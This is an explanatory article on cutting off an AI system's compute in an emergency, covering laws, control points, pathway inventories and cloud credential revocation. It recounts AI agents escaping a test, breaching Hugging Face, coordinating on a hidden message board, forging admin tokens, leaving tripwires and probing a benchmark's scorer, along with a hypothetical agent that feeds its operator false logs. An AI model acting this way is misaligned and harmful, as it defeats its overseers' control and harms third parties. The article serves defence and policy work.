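# Cutting off an AI system's computing in an emergency: what it involves and why it is hard to do fast

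## What an order to cut an AI system's compute covers

Compute severance means ending all the computation associated with an AI system, everywhere the system runs. People impose it from outside as an emergency measure when a system is doing serious harm or has escaped its operators' control. Whether a developer can train a model to accept shutdown is a separate problem. Most of these systems are agents, which write text and also act through other software, such as by running code, sending messages or moving money.

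Two events in 2026 made the subject practical. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped to the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) discusses both events at length. Neither stop amounted to compute severance. The June directive, as Anthropic described it, concerned who could use the models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing whose agents they were, so it could not end the computation behind them.

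"Compute severance" is not a settled term, and the terms used in laws and papers refer to stopping different things. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required a capability for "full shutdown" of models under a developer's control. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of information services, and the EU's AI Act calls for a "stop" button on high-risk systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "compute infrastructure denial", which targets data centers rather than a particular model. Newsom revived the idea in September 2026, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) used the term "emergency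 shutoff, or 'kill switch'".

Several specialists dislike the popular name "kill switch". Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, quotes the Stanford legal researcher Eran Kahana, who prefers "an ecosystem of actions". In the same article, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, calls a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible. A global cutoff is harder mostly because one system can involve many machines and firms. Companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many of them and can't be shut down by unplugging one, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

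### The parts of a deployed agent

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The model behind the agent is stored as numbers called weights. The weights do nothing until someone runs them, which anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can do. The developer loads them onto model servers, which the wholesaler does not operate. These machines are full of specialized chips, and they take in text and return text. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

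The wholesaler runs the agent program, ordinary software on a computer that it rents from a cloud company. This program does everything that reaches the outside world. It reads the mailbox, sends each invoice to the model and acts on the reply through its tools, which here are the accounting database, the mail system and the bank's payment interface. Each tool requires a credential (a password, key or token that lets a program use an account or service), and the program holds these credentials. Anyone who can log in to the cloud account can start a second machine with a second copy of the program. The program and the model both run on chips that need electricity.

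When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request. The email isn't sent until the program executes that request. Perez bases much of the legal argument on this distinction, which also determines what a stop achieves. If the model servers shut down one second after the model approves an invoice, the payment still goes through, because the program already has the reply and the bank credential. If the wholesaler shuts down its own program instead, the model keeps answering every other customer.

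Perez concludes that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential or closing an account will halt it, whatever the model produces. That seems right for the programs and credentials the operators know about. But an agent that has copied a key or started another machine has opened another pathway. A pathway is any route by which the system can keep computing or acting, such as a server, a copy of the model, a queued job, a credential or a tool connection, and severance has to close every one.

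### Six places to halt it

Perez identifies six sites at which someone can interrupt a running agent. Each halt is partial.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there does | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends new output | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the firm using the agent) | Cuts access to a tool | The program, which may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
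| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Ends the program on that machine | A restarted program elsewhere; the model, for all its other users |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Ends answers to requests | The program, with tool calls already under way |
| The compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processors | Chips already in place, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
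| The power supply | Utility or data center | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Anything running at another location |

Even where a halt works completely, effects already produced outside the system remain, such as sent messages and placed orders.

The column on control matters most for anyone drafting an order. An order addressed to the model provider reaches the model and its servers, but not the wholesaler's program, which may hold work in progress and be able to call a different company's model. An order addressed to the wholesaler reaches that program but leaves the model and its servers running. In the usual commercial arrangement no single firm controls all six sites, although a developer that tests its own agents on its own machines may control four of them.

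The map is a legal scholar's scheme, not an engineering survey. Perez presents it as incomplete and warns against reading its numbering as a shutdown sequence. The OpenAI incident has already revealed a place to intervene that the map lacks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged messages by modifying a shared repository of software components that they were supposed only to read. Closing that channel would have hampered their coordination while leaving each agent running.

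The choice of where to intervene also doesn't settle how disruptive a halt will be. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the possible interventions into levels, from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level includes both narrow and broad interventions. On the network, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and in the infrastructure, it can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Each level also has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, and the owner may not be the AI system's developer.

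In their account, the choice of mechanism should depend on the type of incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has left its test environment without the operator's knowledge may call for several broader interventions at once, and the owners of those mechanisms would have to coordinate. Before giving an order, someone has to find out where the incident originates, which mechanism or combination would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check the result.

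Severance has to cover every place where the system gets computing, but the action at each place can be narrow. To sever the wholesaler's agent, the people responsible could end one program, revoke its few credentials, cancel its queued jobs and close its access to the model, without cutting power to any data center. Blunter measures become attractive when nobody can say which machines the system is using.

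### Measures that resemble severance

In public debate, several weaker or different measures go by the same names as an order to cut compute. Suspending a user closes one account, but the model keeps running for everyone else. Withdrawing a model from sale goes further, but it also restricts access rather than computing. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12, it kept the model, trained a classifier (a filtering model) to block the way of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government, and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

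Isolation restricts what an AI system can access but leaves it running. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the highest risk level for cyberattack capability in its safety framework. The company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into test environments with restricted network and tool access. Perez notes that development continued. Isolation may be the better choice when a developer still wants to study a model's behavior, but it depends on containment, which had failed in OpenAI's July test.

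Unlike cutting off compute, deleting a model's weights does not by itself stop the system, since a server that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep answering after someone erases the file. Deletion also destroys evidence and rules out a restart from that copy. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would instead require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the operating data that the system records. Someone could use the preserved weights to restart the system, so whoever keeps them has to guard them.

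Security teams usually divide an incident into phases: they detect it, contain it, remove its cause and recover. Cutting off an AI system's compute is part of containment. Gruetzemacher, who adapts these phases to AI systems outside human control, says containment does not have to destroy the system as long as it can no longer operate freely. Removal comes next, before anyone lifts containment, because doing so too early restores the conditions that existed before. Gruetzemacher also lists the danger that a system has left dormant copies of itself on scattered devices. Dormant copies perform no computation, so an order to cut compute could succeed in full and still miss them.

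Gruetzemacher's framework deals only with catastrophes, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and no incident in 2026 came close to that. But each phase depends on the one before it in smaller incidents too, so an order can cover only what responders found in the detection phase. RAND cautions in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

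### How wide the order reaches

"Shut it down" can refer to at least four different things. The narrowest is a single agent, meaning one program with its credentials and running jobs. Stopping it leaves other agents that use the same model running, which is appropriate if the fault lies in that agent's instructions or permissions but not if it lies in the model.

An order can instead name a model version. This cuts off every agent that relies on that version, including thousands that were doing nothing wrong. The same model can also have more than one product name. The June directive named both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while a small group of approved organizations received Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. An order naming only Fable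 5 would have left the same model running as Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions.

An order against all copies and derivatives of a model is broader still, and it requires a definition of "derivative". The California Legislature included unmodified copies, copies with changes made after training, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with less than a set amount of computing, initially 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning at or above that amount, if it cost more than $10 million, produced a new "covered model", and the firm that did the work became its developer. A heavily retrained model could therefore have the same faults as the original but fall outside an order against it.

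The broadest orders also cover training runs. Training now includes more than learning from text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with tools, and software rewards success, so the model is already acting before any customer sees it. An order limited to deployed models would not stop that computation.

### Two attempts at a legal wording

American legislators have come closest to writing down such an order in two bills, California's S.B. 1047 and the U.S. House's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, and H.R. 9917 was still in committee in the fall of 2026.

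The California Legislature defined a result. "Full shutdown" meant the cessation of operation of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

A covered model was initially one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The developer had to have the shutdown capability in place before training began. The definition of a full shutdown includes stopping training, but it covers only copies of a model "controlled" by the developer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people's copies are outside its control, so a full shutdown would leave them running.

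The AI Kill Switch Act lists actions instead. A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference;
- terminate user access;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

An order could require any of these, in proportion to the incident, whereas the California definition described a single all-or-nothing state. Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider requiring gentler steps, including slowing inference, reducing the system's compute allocation, and switching to a backup or an earlier version.

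The House bill does not define "shut down". The phrase appears separately from "stop inference", so it presumably means more than that, but the text does not mention training. An order under the bill could apply to a broader range of systems than one in California, because the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" includes software and hardware that operate autonomously using AI. That would include an agent program if the covered company runs it. However, the bill covers few companies, because a company must offer the technology to third parties and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill excludes a model that its developer uses only in-house and might exclude one released this year, though the Secretary could revise the definitions by rule.

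Perez observes that none of the four House measures covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and that neither bill sets an order in which to apply its measures. The older bill did more about servers. It required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models, once that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The developer and the cluster operator would then both have had to be able to stop the same system, each on the machines it controlled. The wholesaler's rented computer would not have qualified as a cluster, which had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Under either bill, the wholesaler's agent program could have kept running, with its bank credential, after the developer had complied in full.

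## Finding every place the system runs

An order to cut off the wholesaler's agent reaches only the pathways that someone has listed, and usually no list exists before the emergency. The engineers and security staff handling it have to assemble one from records that several firms keep for other purposes, such as billing or scheduling. This can take a long time even inside one company. On July 19, 2026, an alert led OpenAI to the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Ten days later, the company was still finding and shutting down a version of the model behind most of the attack.

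### Building the list

Responders start with whatever raised the alarm. Suppose the wholesaler's bank reports odd payments made with a particular token. Responders look up which machine used that token, which cloud account pays for the machine, what else runs in the account and which model those programs call. They then look up the new names and addresses they find, and repeat this until a full round turns up nothing new. Most of the information comes from seven kinds of record.

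| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment registry (a firm's own list of the models and software it has put into service) | Which version runs where, and which team answers for it | Anything a team started without registering it |
| Cloud inventory and bills | The machines in a known account, by region, and their cost | Accounts that nobody has connected with the system; machines that someone else pays for |
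| Machine identities (names or certificates by which programs recognize one another) | Which program made a request | Which of several programs sharing one identity made it; use of a stolen identity |
| Network flow records (which address contacted which, when, and how much data passed) | Machines in contact with a model server or a tool, including unregistered ones | The origin of traffic that passed through a relay |
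| Credential issuance logs | Which keys and tokens a service gave out, to whom and until when | Copies made after issue; forged tokens |
| Job queues and schedulers | Work that is waiting to start or set to repeat | Timers inside a program; queues at other firms |
| Records of who holds the weights | The developer's own copies, saved versions and licensed copies | Stolen copies; copies already loaded into a server's memory |

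No single firm holds all seven. The model provider can see requests arriving with the wholesaler's key, but not what the agent program does with the replies. The cloud company can see the rented machine, but not the bank token in its memory. The bank can see the token, but very little about what is using it. To join these records, responders need something that appears in more than one of them, such as an internet address with an exact time.

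The most useful finding is often a mismatch between two records. If a machine appears in the flow records but in no registry, the wholesaler's staff may have forgotten to register it, or it may be a pathway the agent opened itself.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes weaknesses in the company's identity and credential records. Many research workloads shared one credential for the internal store of software packages, so responders could not tell from the credential alone which agent had made a request. Agents later stole the key that the store used to sign administrator tokens, and made their own tokens. Forged tokens never pass through the service that issues and logs genuine ones, so revoking every token in the log misses them. Unless responders also replace the key, the thief can make more.

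### Pathways that searches miss

Some pathways are idle during the search, and others have a different name or a different owner from the system that raised the alarm.

- Scheduled and batch jobs do nothing for most of the day. If the wholesaler's agent reconciles its accounts at 2 a.m., a search for running programs at noon won't find that job.
- Sub-agents are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. They may run on other machines, under other credentials, and outlast the agent that started them.
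- Fallback regions hold a spare copy of a service in another part of the world. The spare may be no more than a configuration file until the main copy fails, and recovery software may treat an emergency stop as a failure.
- Test environments often lack the monitoring that companies apply to released products.
- Fine-tuned derivatives run under names of their own, so a search for the original model's name passes over them.
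- Customers' private deployments run on machines that the developer can't inspect.
- Several clouds may sell the same model. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and also through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each company keeps its own customer accounts and logs.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical case that combines several of these. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model, fine-tunes them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased machines. The license limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations. It also creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete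 inventory of its access, and it feeds the firm false logs. The developer's records would show one license and the firm's registry would show one agent, while evidence of everything else would be scattered among the victims.

### Why a running model is harder to find than a training run

Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are, as Colgan and colleagues put it, "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have produced it.

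Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, as an example with invented round numbers illustrates. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each chip manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, finishing in 90 days takes about 31,000 chips. A server that answers requests has to hold the weights in memory and perform about two operations per weight for each token. At one byte per weight, this model occupies 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each.

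The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, so developers keep them close together in very large buildings with very large power supplies. Copies that serve requests don't need to communicate with one another, so an operator can spread them over many sites. A popular service may run thousands of copies and use as many chips in total as the training did, but any one copy is enough to keep the system running. One eight-chip server draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, which doesn't stand out in a data center that uses thousands of times as much. The agent program is even harder to spot because it needs no special chips.

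Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a harmless example. To analyze the July attack, the company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own infrastructure. An outside investigator looking for that deployment would have had no provider's request log to check.

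### Tracing the July 2026 attack to its source

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own machines about a week before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. Finding out whose they were depended on records that two companies held separately.

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message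 board. The ones that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On July 11 the agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. By OpenAI's count, they then ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for the site, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several clusters of machines. They worked from a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and passed information through other public services. The trail Hugging Face could see therefore led to machines that were not part of OpenAI's test.

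Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses language models to sort security signals. It fixed the flaws, removed the intruders' footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It could do all this without knowing the source of the attack, because every pathway ended on machines it controlled. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it could not tell whether the intruder was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

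Hugging Face recovered a detailed account of the attack. It retrieved the agents' logs from the machine they had been working from while it was stopping the intrusion, and it later published a timeline covering about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. But the timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), attributes all this to "the agent", in the singular. The number of attackers, about 700, became public only with the August investigation. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that there were earlier believed to be one or two. Someone drafting a stop order from Hugging Face's evidence could have named a single agent and left hundreds running.

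It is also hard to tell how much Hugging Face contributed to the decline in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended by the morning of July 12, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents with their scorer. Meanwhile, tests of the same kind continued on OpenAI's own computers, and on July 19 agents there gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

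OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded the package store, and OpenAI rebuilt it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling that outage did not know about the message board. Some people in the company therefore knew of a pathway that its responders were unaware of.

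OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. On July 17 it wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of identities in the package store, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realized it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

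That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an "AI agent framework". OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible. Perez gives the delay as four days, measured from Hugging Face's disclosure to the match. The match came nine days after the first command on a Hugging Face server.

After responders knew the source, they still had to find every place the system was running. In the first hours of July 20, according to OpenAI, they shut down six pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) and deleted 22 administrator accounts, all of which the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had been using for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used the research model's family. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference related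 to the model and to models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training). This checkpoint had been receiving little traffic, which may be why the earlier search missed it.

The list of places to check was also growing outside OpenAI's systems. In a July 28 update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Wijk and colleagues describe how agents had also set up automatic tripwires that sent information back to the message board after the agents themselves had stopped running.

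Searching by model name is risky. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. That model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a search limited to the two models involved would have missed it.

Better monitoring might have made much of this search unnecessary. OpenAI ran its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, over the records of the incident and concluded that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This was OpenAI's own retrospective test, and the company has since tuned the monitors with hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

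### How likely is a complete list?

Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 40 pathways and responders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 40 is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the chance for each is 99.9%, the chance of finding all 40 rises to about 96%. To be 99% sure of a complete list, they would need about a 99.975% chance for each, or one miss in 4,000. Coverage of 99%, which most audits would count as a success, therefore leaves a one in three chance that something is still running after severance, perhaps with a credential that lets it start copies elsewhere.

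The simple calculation assumes that responders find or miss each pathway independently, which is unrealistic because records tend to fail in blocks. If a cloud inventory leaves out a region, everything in that region is missing from the list. In the extreme case, where responders find either all 40 pathways or none, a probability of 0.99 for each gives a 99% chance of a complete list and a 1% chance of an empty one. Linked failures make a complete list more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they leave out many more pathways when the list is incomplete.

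Some pathways are also harder to find than others. If responders are certain to find 39 pathways and have a 0.6 probability of finding the fortieth, the average probability is 0.99, but the chance of a complete list is only 60%. An agent trying to avoid detection would produce this pattern by hiding a few pathways well and leaving the rest as they were.

A more basic difficulty is that responders don't know there are 40. They can estimate the total with the mark-and-recapture method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a search of the registries finds 30 pathways and a separate search of network records finds 28, with 24 on both lists. The network search found 24 of the 30 registered pathways, or 80%. If it found the same share of all pathways, the total is 28 ÷ 0.8 = 35. The two searches together found 34, so about one is probably missing. The estimate is too low when the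 same pathways are hard to find by both methods. For example, it would miss an unregistered machine that rarely uses the network.

Wijk and colleagues had to judge how complete their evidence was. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which staff had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. A later search for traces of the message board produced 1,196. Together, the two sets contained roughly 1,300 transcripts, so the first had left out about 1,000. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they could read a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

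The investigators got those good figures long after the attack had ended, with OpenAI's cooperation and about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. Their sample also came from the main board, so they could not use it to measure what agents had exchanged through other services, though scans of the transcripts suggested that those exchanges were a small minority.

### Proposals that would shorten the search

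Governments could keep records of where AI chips are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technological hurdles to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centers periodically. It gave a medium readiness rating to concentrating AI computing in a small number of registered data centers. Hardware that lets an authority verify a chip's location remotely rated low, meaning that not even working prototypes exist.

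A high rating means governments could build such a system, not that the records already exist. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking will become harder the longer governments wait to start. Complete records would narrow the search for model servers to a known set of buildings. They wouldn't show which model a chip is running, so responders could know the address of every eight-chip server in a region and still not know which one to switch off. Chip records also wouldn't help responders find an agent program on an ordinary rented computer.

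Cloud providers can run customer checks to verify who is renting their machines, but these checks don't show where a system is running. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to record a customer's identity and means of payment, but only above the computing threshold that also triggered the operators' shutdown duty. Serving a model or running an agent program would take far less computing than that. A threshold low enough to catch these uses would also cover many ordinary cloud customers, reducing their privacy and adding paperwork.

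Identity checks would also have been of limited use in the July incident. The agents used other people's accounts, so even a perfect check would have led responders to an innocent customer of Modal. That customer could have shut the program down, but the check would not have revealed its source. The hypothetical firm that Colgan and colleagues describe would have passed the check too, and its good standing keeps the agent's extra credentials from drawing suspicion. Customer checks are probably most useful for finding the other accounts of a customer whom responders already suspect.

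An agent identifier is a label on each request an agent makes, giving the agent's name, the model it runs on and the firm responsible. If Hugging Face had found such labels in its logs, it could have called OpenAI on the first day. But an agent that breaks into other companies' systems with stolen credentials is unlikely to attach its own label, and a relay may remove it. Among firms that don't know one another, identifiers would mainly help with agents that misbehave because of a fault and don't try to hide.

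Labels are more likely to work inside a single firm, because the operator can attach them where the agent can't remove them, such as on the model server, which has to process every request. OpenAI is developing a similar company-wide tool to find and halt test runs by workload, type of agent or type of task. Of all these proposals, it fits the July evidence best, since OpenAI was slow largely because it failed to connect records it already had. But the tool would have caught the July 29 checkpoint only if someone had labeled that checkpoint as part of the same family.

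## Stopping access, credentials and software in the cloud

Once responders have even an incomplete list of pathways, they can start closing them by software command. For the wholesaler's invoice agent, they can do this in five places: the model's interface, the agent's credentials, the agent program, the model servers, and the cloud account billed for the program's machine. Some commands work within seconds. Others take minutes to spread through a cloud, and a token already in use may keep working for an hour or more.

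### Refusing requests at the model's interface

Every request to a hosted model passes through an interface that checks the customer's key. The provider can cut off a customer by disabling the key, suspending the account behind it, or removing the model version from those the interface accepts. The customer can also delete its own key. New requests fail once the change has reached all the machines that check keys, usually within seconds or minutes.

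Stopping requests already under way takes a separate command. The model may be halfway through a long answer, or the provider may have accepted a batch of requests to process overnight. The agent program also keeps running, and may switch to another company's model.

A developer that sells its model through several clouds has to arrange for each of them to refuse requests. Even within one cloud, blocking requests in a single region may only shift them to another. The Azure OpenAI service, for example, can route a customer's requests across several regions, depending on the type of deployment, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

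*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the controls that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer over models in use. One of the 20 mechanisms it covers is a four-part "off-switch", which all four vendors provide only partially.

- **Throttle.** All four vendors limit how many requests a customer can send, and they can lower the limit without building anything new. Anthropic's published limits run from 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier to 4,000 in its fourth.
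- **Suspend.** Anthropic's usage policy describes an escalation from throttling a customer to suspending and then terminating its access. Google has separate consent and revocation procedures for some advanced models, including Claude Fable.
- **Retire.** OpenAI announces a model's retirement in advance by email and on a web page, and Amazon and Google follow their standard procedures for ending a service.
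- **Terminate.** Ansari's definition includes shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. The evidence listed for the four vendors contains no procedure for doing so.

Throttling slows an agent but doesn't stop it. At 50 requests a minute, the wholesaler's agent could still approve 3,000 invoices an hour if each took one request. Of the documented procedures, only retirement removes a model for everyone. Vendors designed it for orderly product changes, with notice and time for customers to migrate, but a provider can skip the notice, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5.

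Ansari rates the off-switch as deployable today, but only against misbehaving users and only if the firm running the model cooperates. Ansari rates it inadequate against a highly capable adversary who retrains the model. The survey relies mostly on vendors' documentation, so it shows that the procedures exist but not how fast they work.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises firms to have at least one containment action they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. For the first hour, it recommends blocking known bad inputs, turning on content filters and restricting access. A firm could take all three steps on time and still have the agent program running.

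### Revoking credentials and tool access

To cut the program off from its tools, responders list its credentials and find out who issued each one. They get each issuer to refuse renewals, then get every service that accepts the credential to reject it. The wholesaler's staff can do this for the accounting database and the mail system, but only the bank can cancel the bank token.

Getting services to reject a token is the hard part, because many of them never check with the issuer that it is still valid. A signed token contains the holder's identity and permissions, an expiry time, and a digital signature that covers all of them. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the signature itself, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But because the service doesn't contact the issuer, it will keep accepting a one-hour token for almost the full hour even if the issuer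 cancels it a second after issuing it.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes several ways to shorten that period, each of which slows down ordinary work. The service can check every token with a central checker, which adds a network trip to each transaction. The issuer can make all tokens expire after, say, five minutes, so programs have to keep renewing them. Or each token can refer to the token it came from, and the service can check the whole chain. Revoking one token would then also disable any tokens an agent had derived from it for its sub-agents, but the check takes longer as the chain grows.

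*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls for a contractual "kill switch" that would invalidate every credential derived from a revoked one, whether or not the agent cooperates. This works only if the services that receive the derived credentials check where they came from. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that derived credentials and approvals that a service has already stored may survive ordinary token revocation.

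Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. In Microsoft's example, an administrator deletes a user's account, and the deletion might take up to an hour to take effect in Azure DevOps. Under continuous access evaluation, Entra, the Microsoft identity service that issues the tokens, notifies services of such events directly, so they can reject a token before it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the general release of continuous access evaluation to January 2022.

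The notices usually arrive almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Only some services subscribe to them, and the system doesn't support guest accounts. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the notices rather than expiry to end access. If a notice failed to arrive, a canceled token could work for much longer than under the old system.

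Agent programs usually sign in as software, not as people, and fast removal of access is newer for software identities. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that some software identities can now lose access to Microsoft Graph, an interface to company data, within minutes instead of after 60 to 90 minutes. The program has to request the feature, so an agent set up without it would keep the longer delay.

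### The 30-second gap in an AWS revocation

Amazon Web Services (AWS) can't revoke a temporary credential after issuing it, as its *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains, but it checks the credential's permissions at every request. Responders therefore leave the credential in place and remove all its permissions. Waiting for it to expire could take hours, since AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a lifetime of 15 minutes to 36 hours.

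Programs on AWS often get their permissions by taking on a "role", which gives them a temporary credential. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that revokes a role's active sessions. Clicking it attaches a rule to the role that denies all access to anyone who took on the role before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. The 30 seconds allow time for the rule to spread. The rule doesn't affect anyone who takes on the role later.

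That is sensible when a thief has stolen one session, since legitimate users can sign in again. But if the problem is the wholesaler's agent program itself, and it can still take on the role, it could get a new credential and resume work in about half a minute. Before they click the button, responders have to remove the program's right to take on the role, or deny the role all permissions regardless of when a session began.

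A rule on a role also affects every other program that uses the role. AWS can single out an agent by its "source identity", a label that stays attached when a program uses one role to take on another. The label could carry over to an agent's sub-agents if someone set it when the first session began. Responders can't revoke sessions of the roles that AWS links to its own services, or change the permissions of an account's root user, which has full control of the account.

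Much of this is too complicated to work out during an emergency. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets*, which covers a related type of session, assumes the customer has already prepared a deny-all policy and recommends automating most of the steps.

### How long permission changes take to spread

A machine that checks requests cannot apply a new access rule until the rule reaches it. Clouds keep copies of their permission data in many places and update them at different times, so for a while the same credential may fail in one region and work in another. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that people may still be able to use a role that an administrator has just revoked.

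| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Permission policy at AWS | Possibly a few minutes |
| Permission policy at Google Cloud | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer |
| Group membership at Google Cloud | Typically several minutes, possibly hours |
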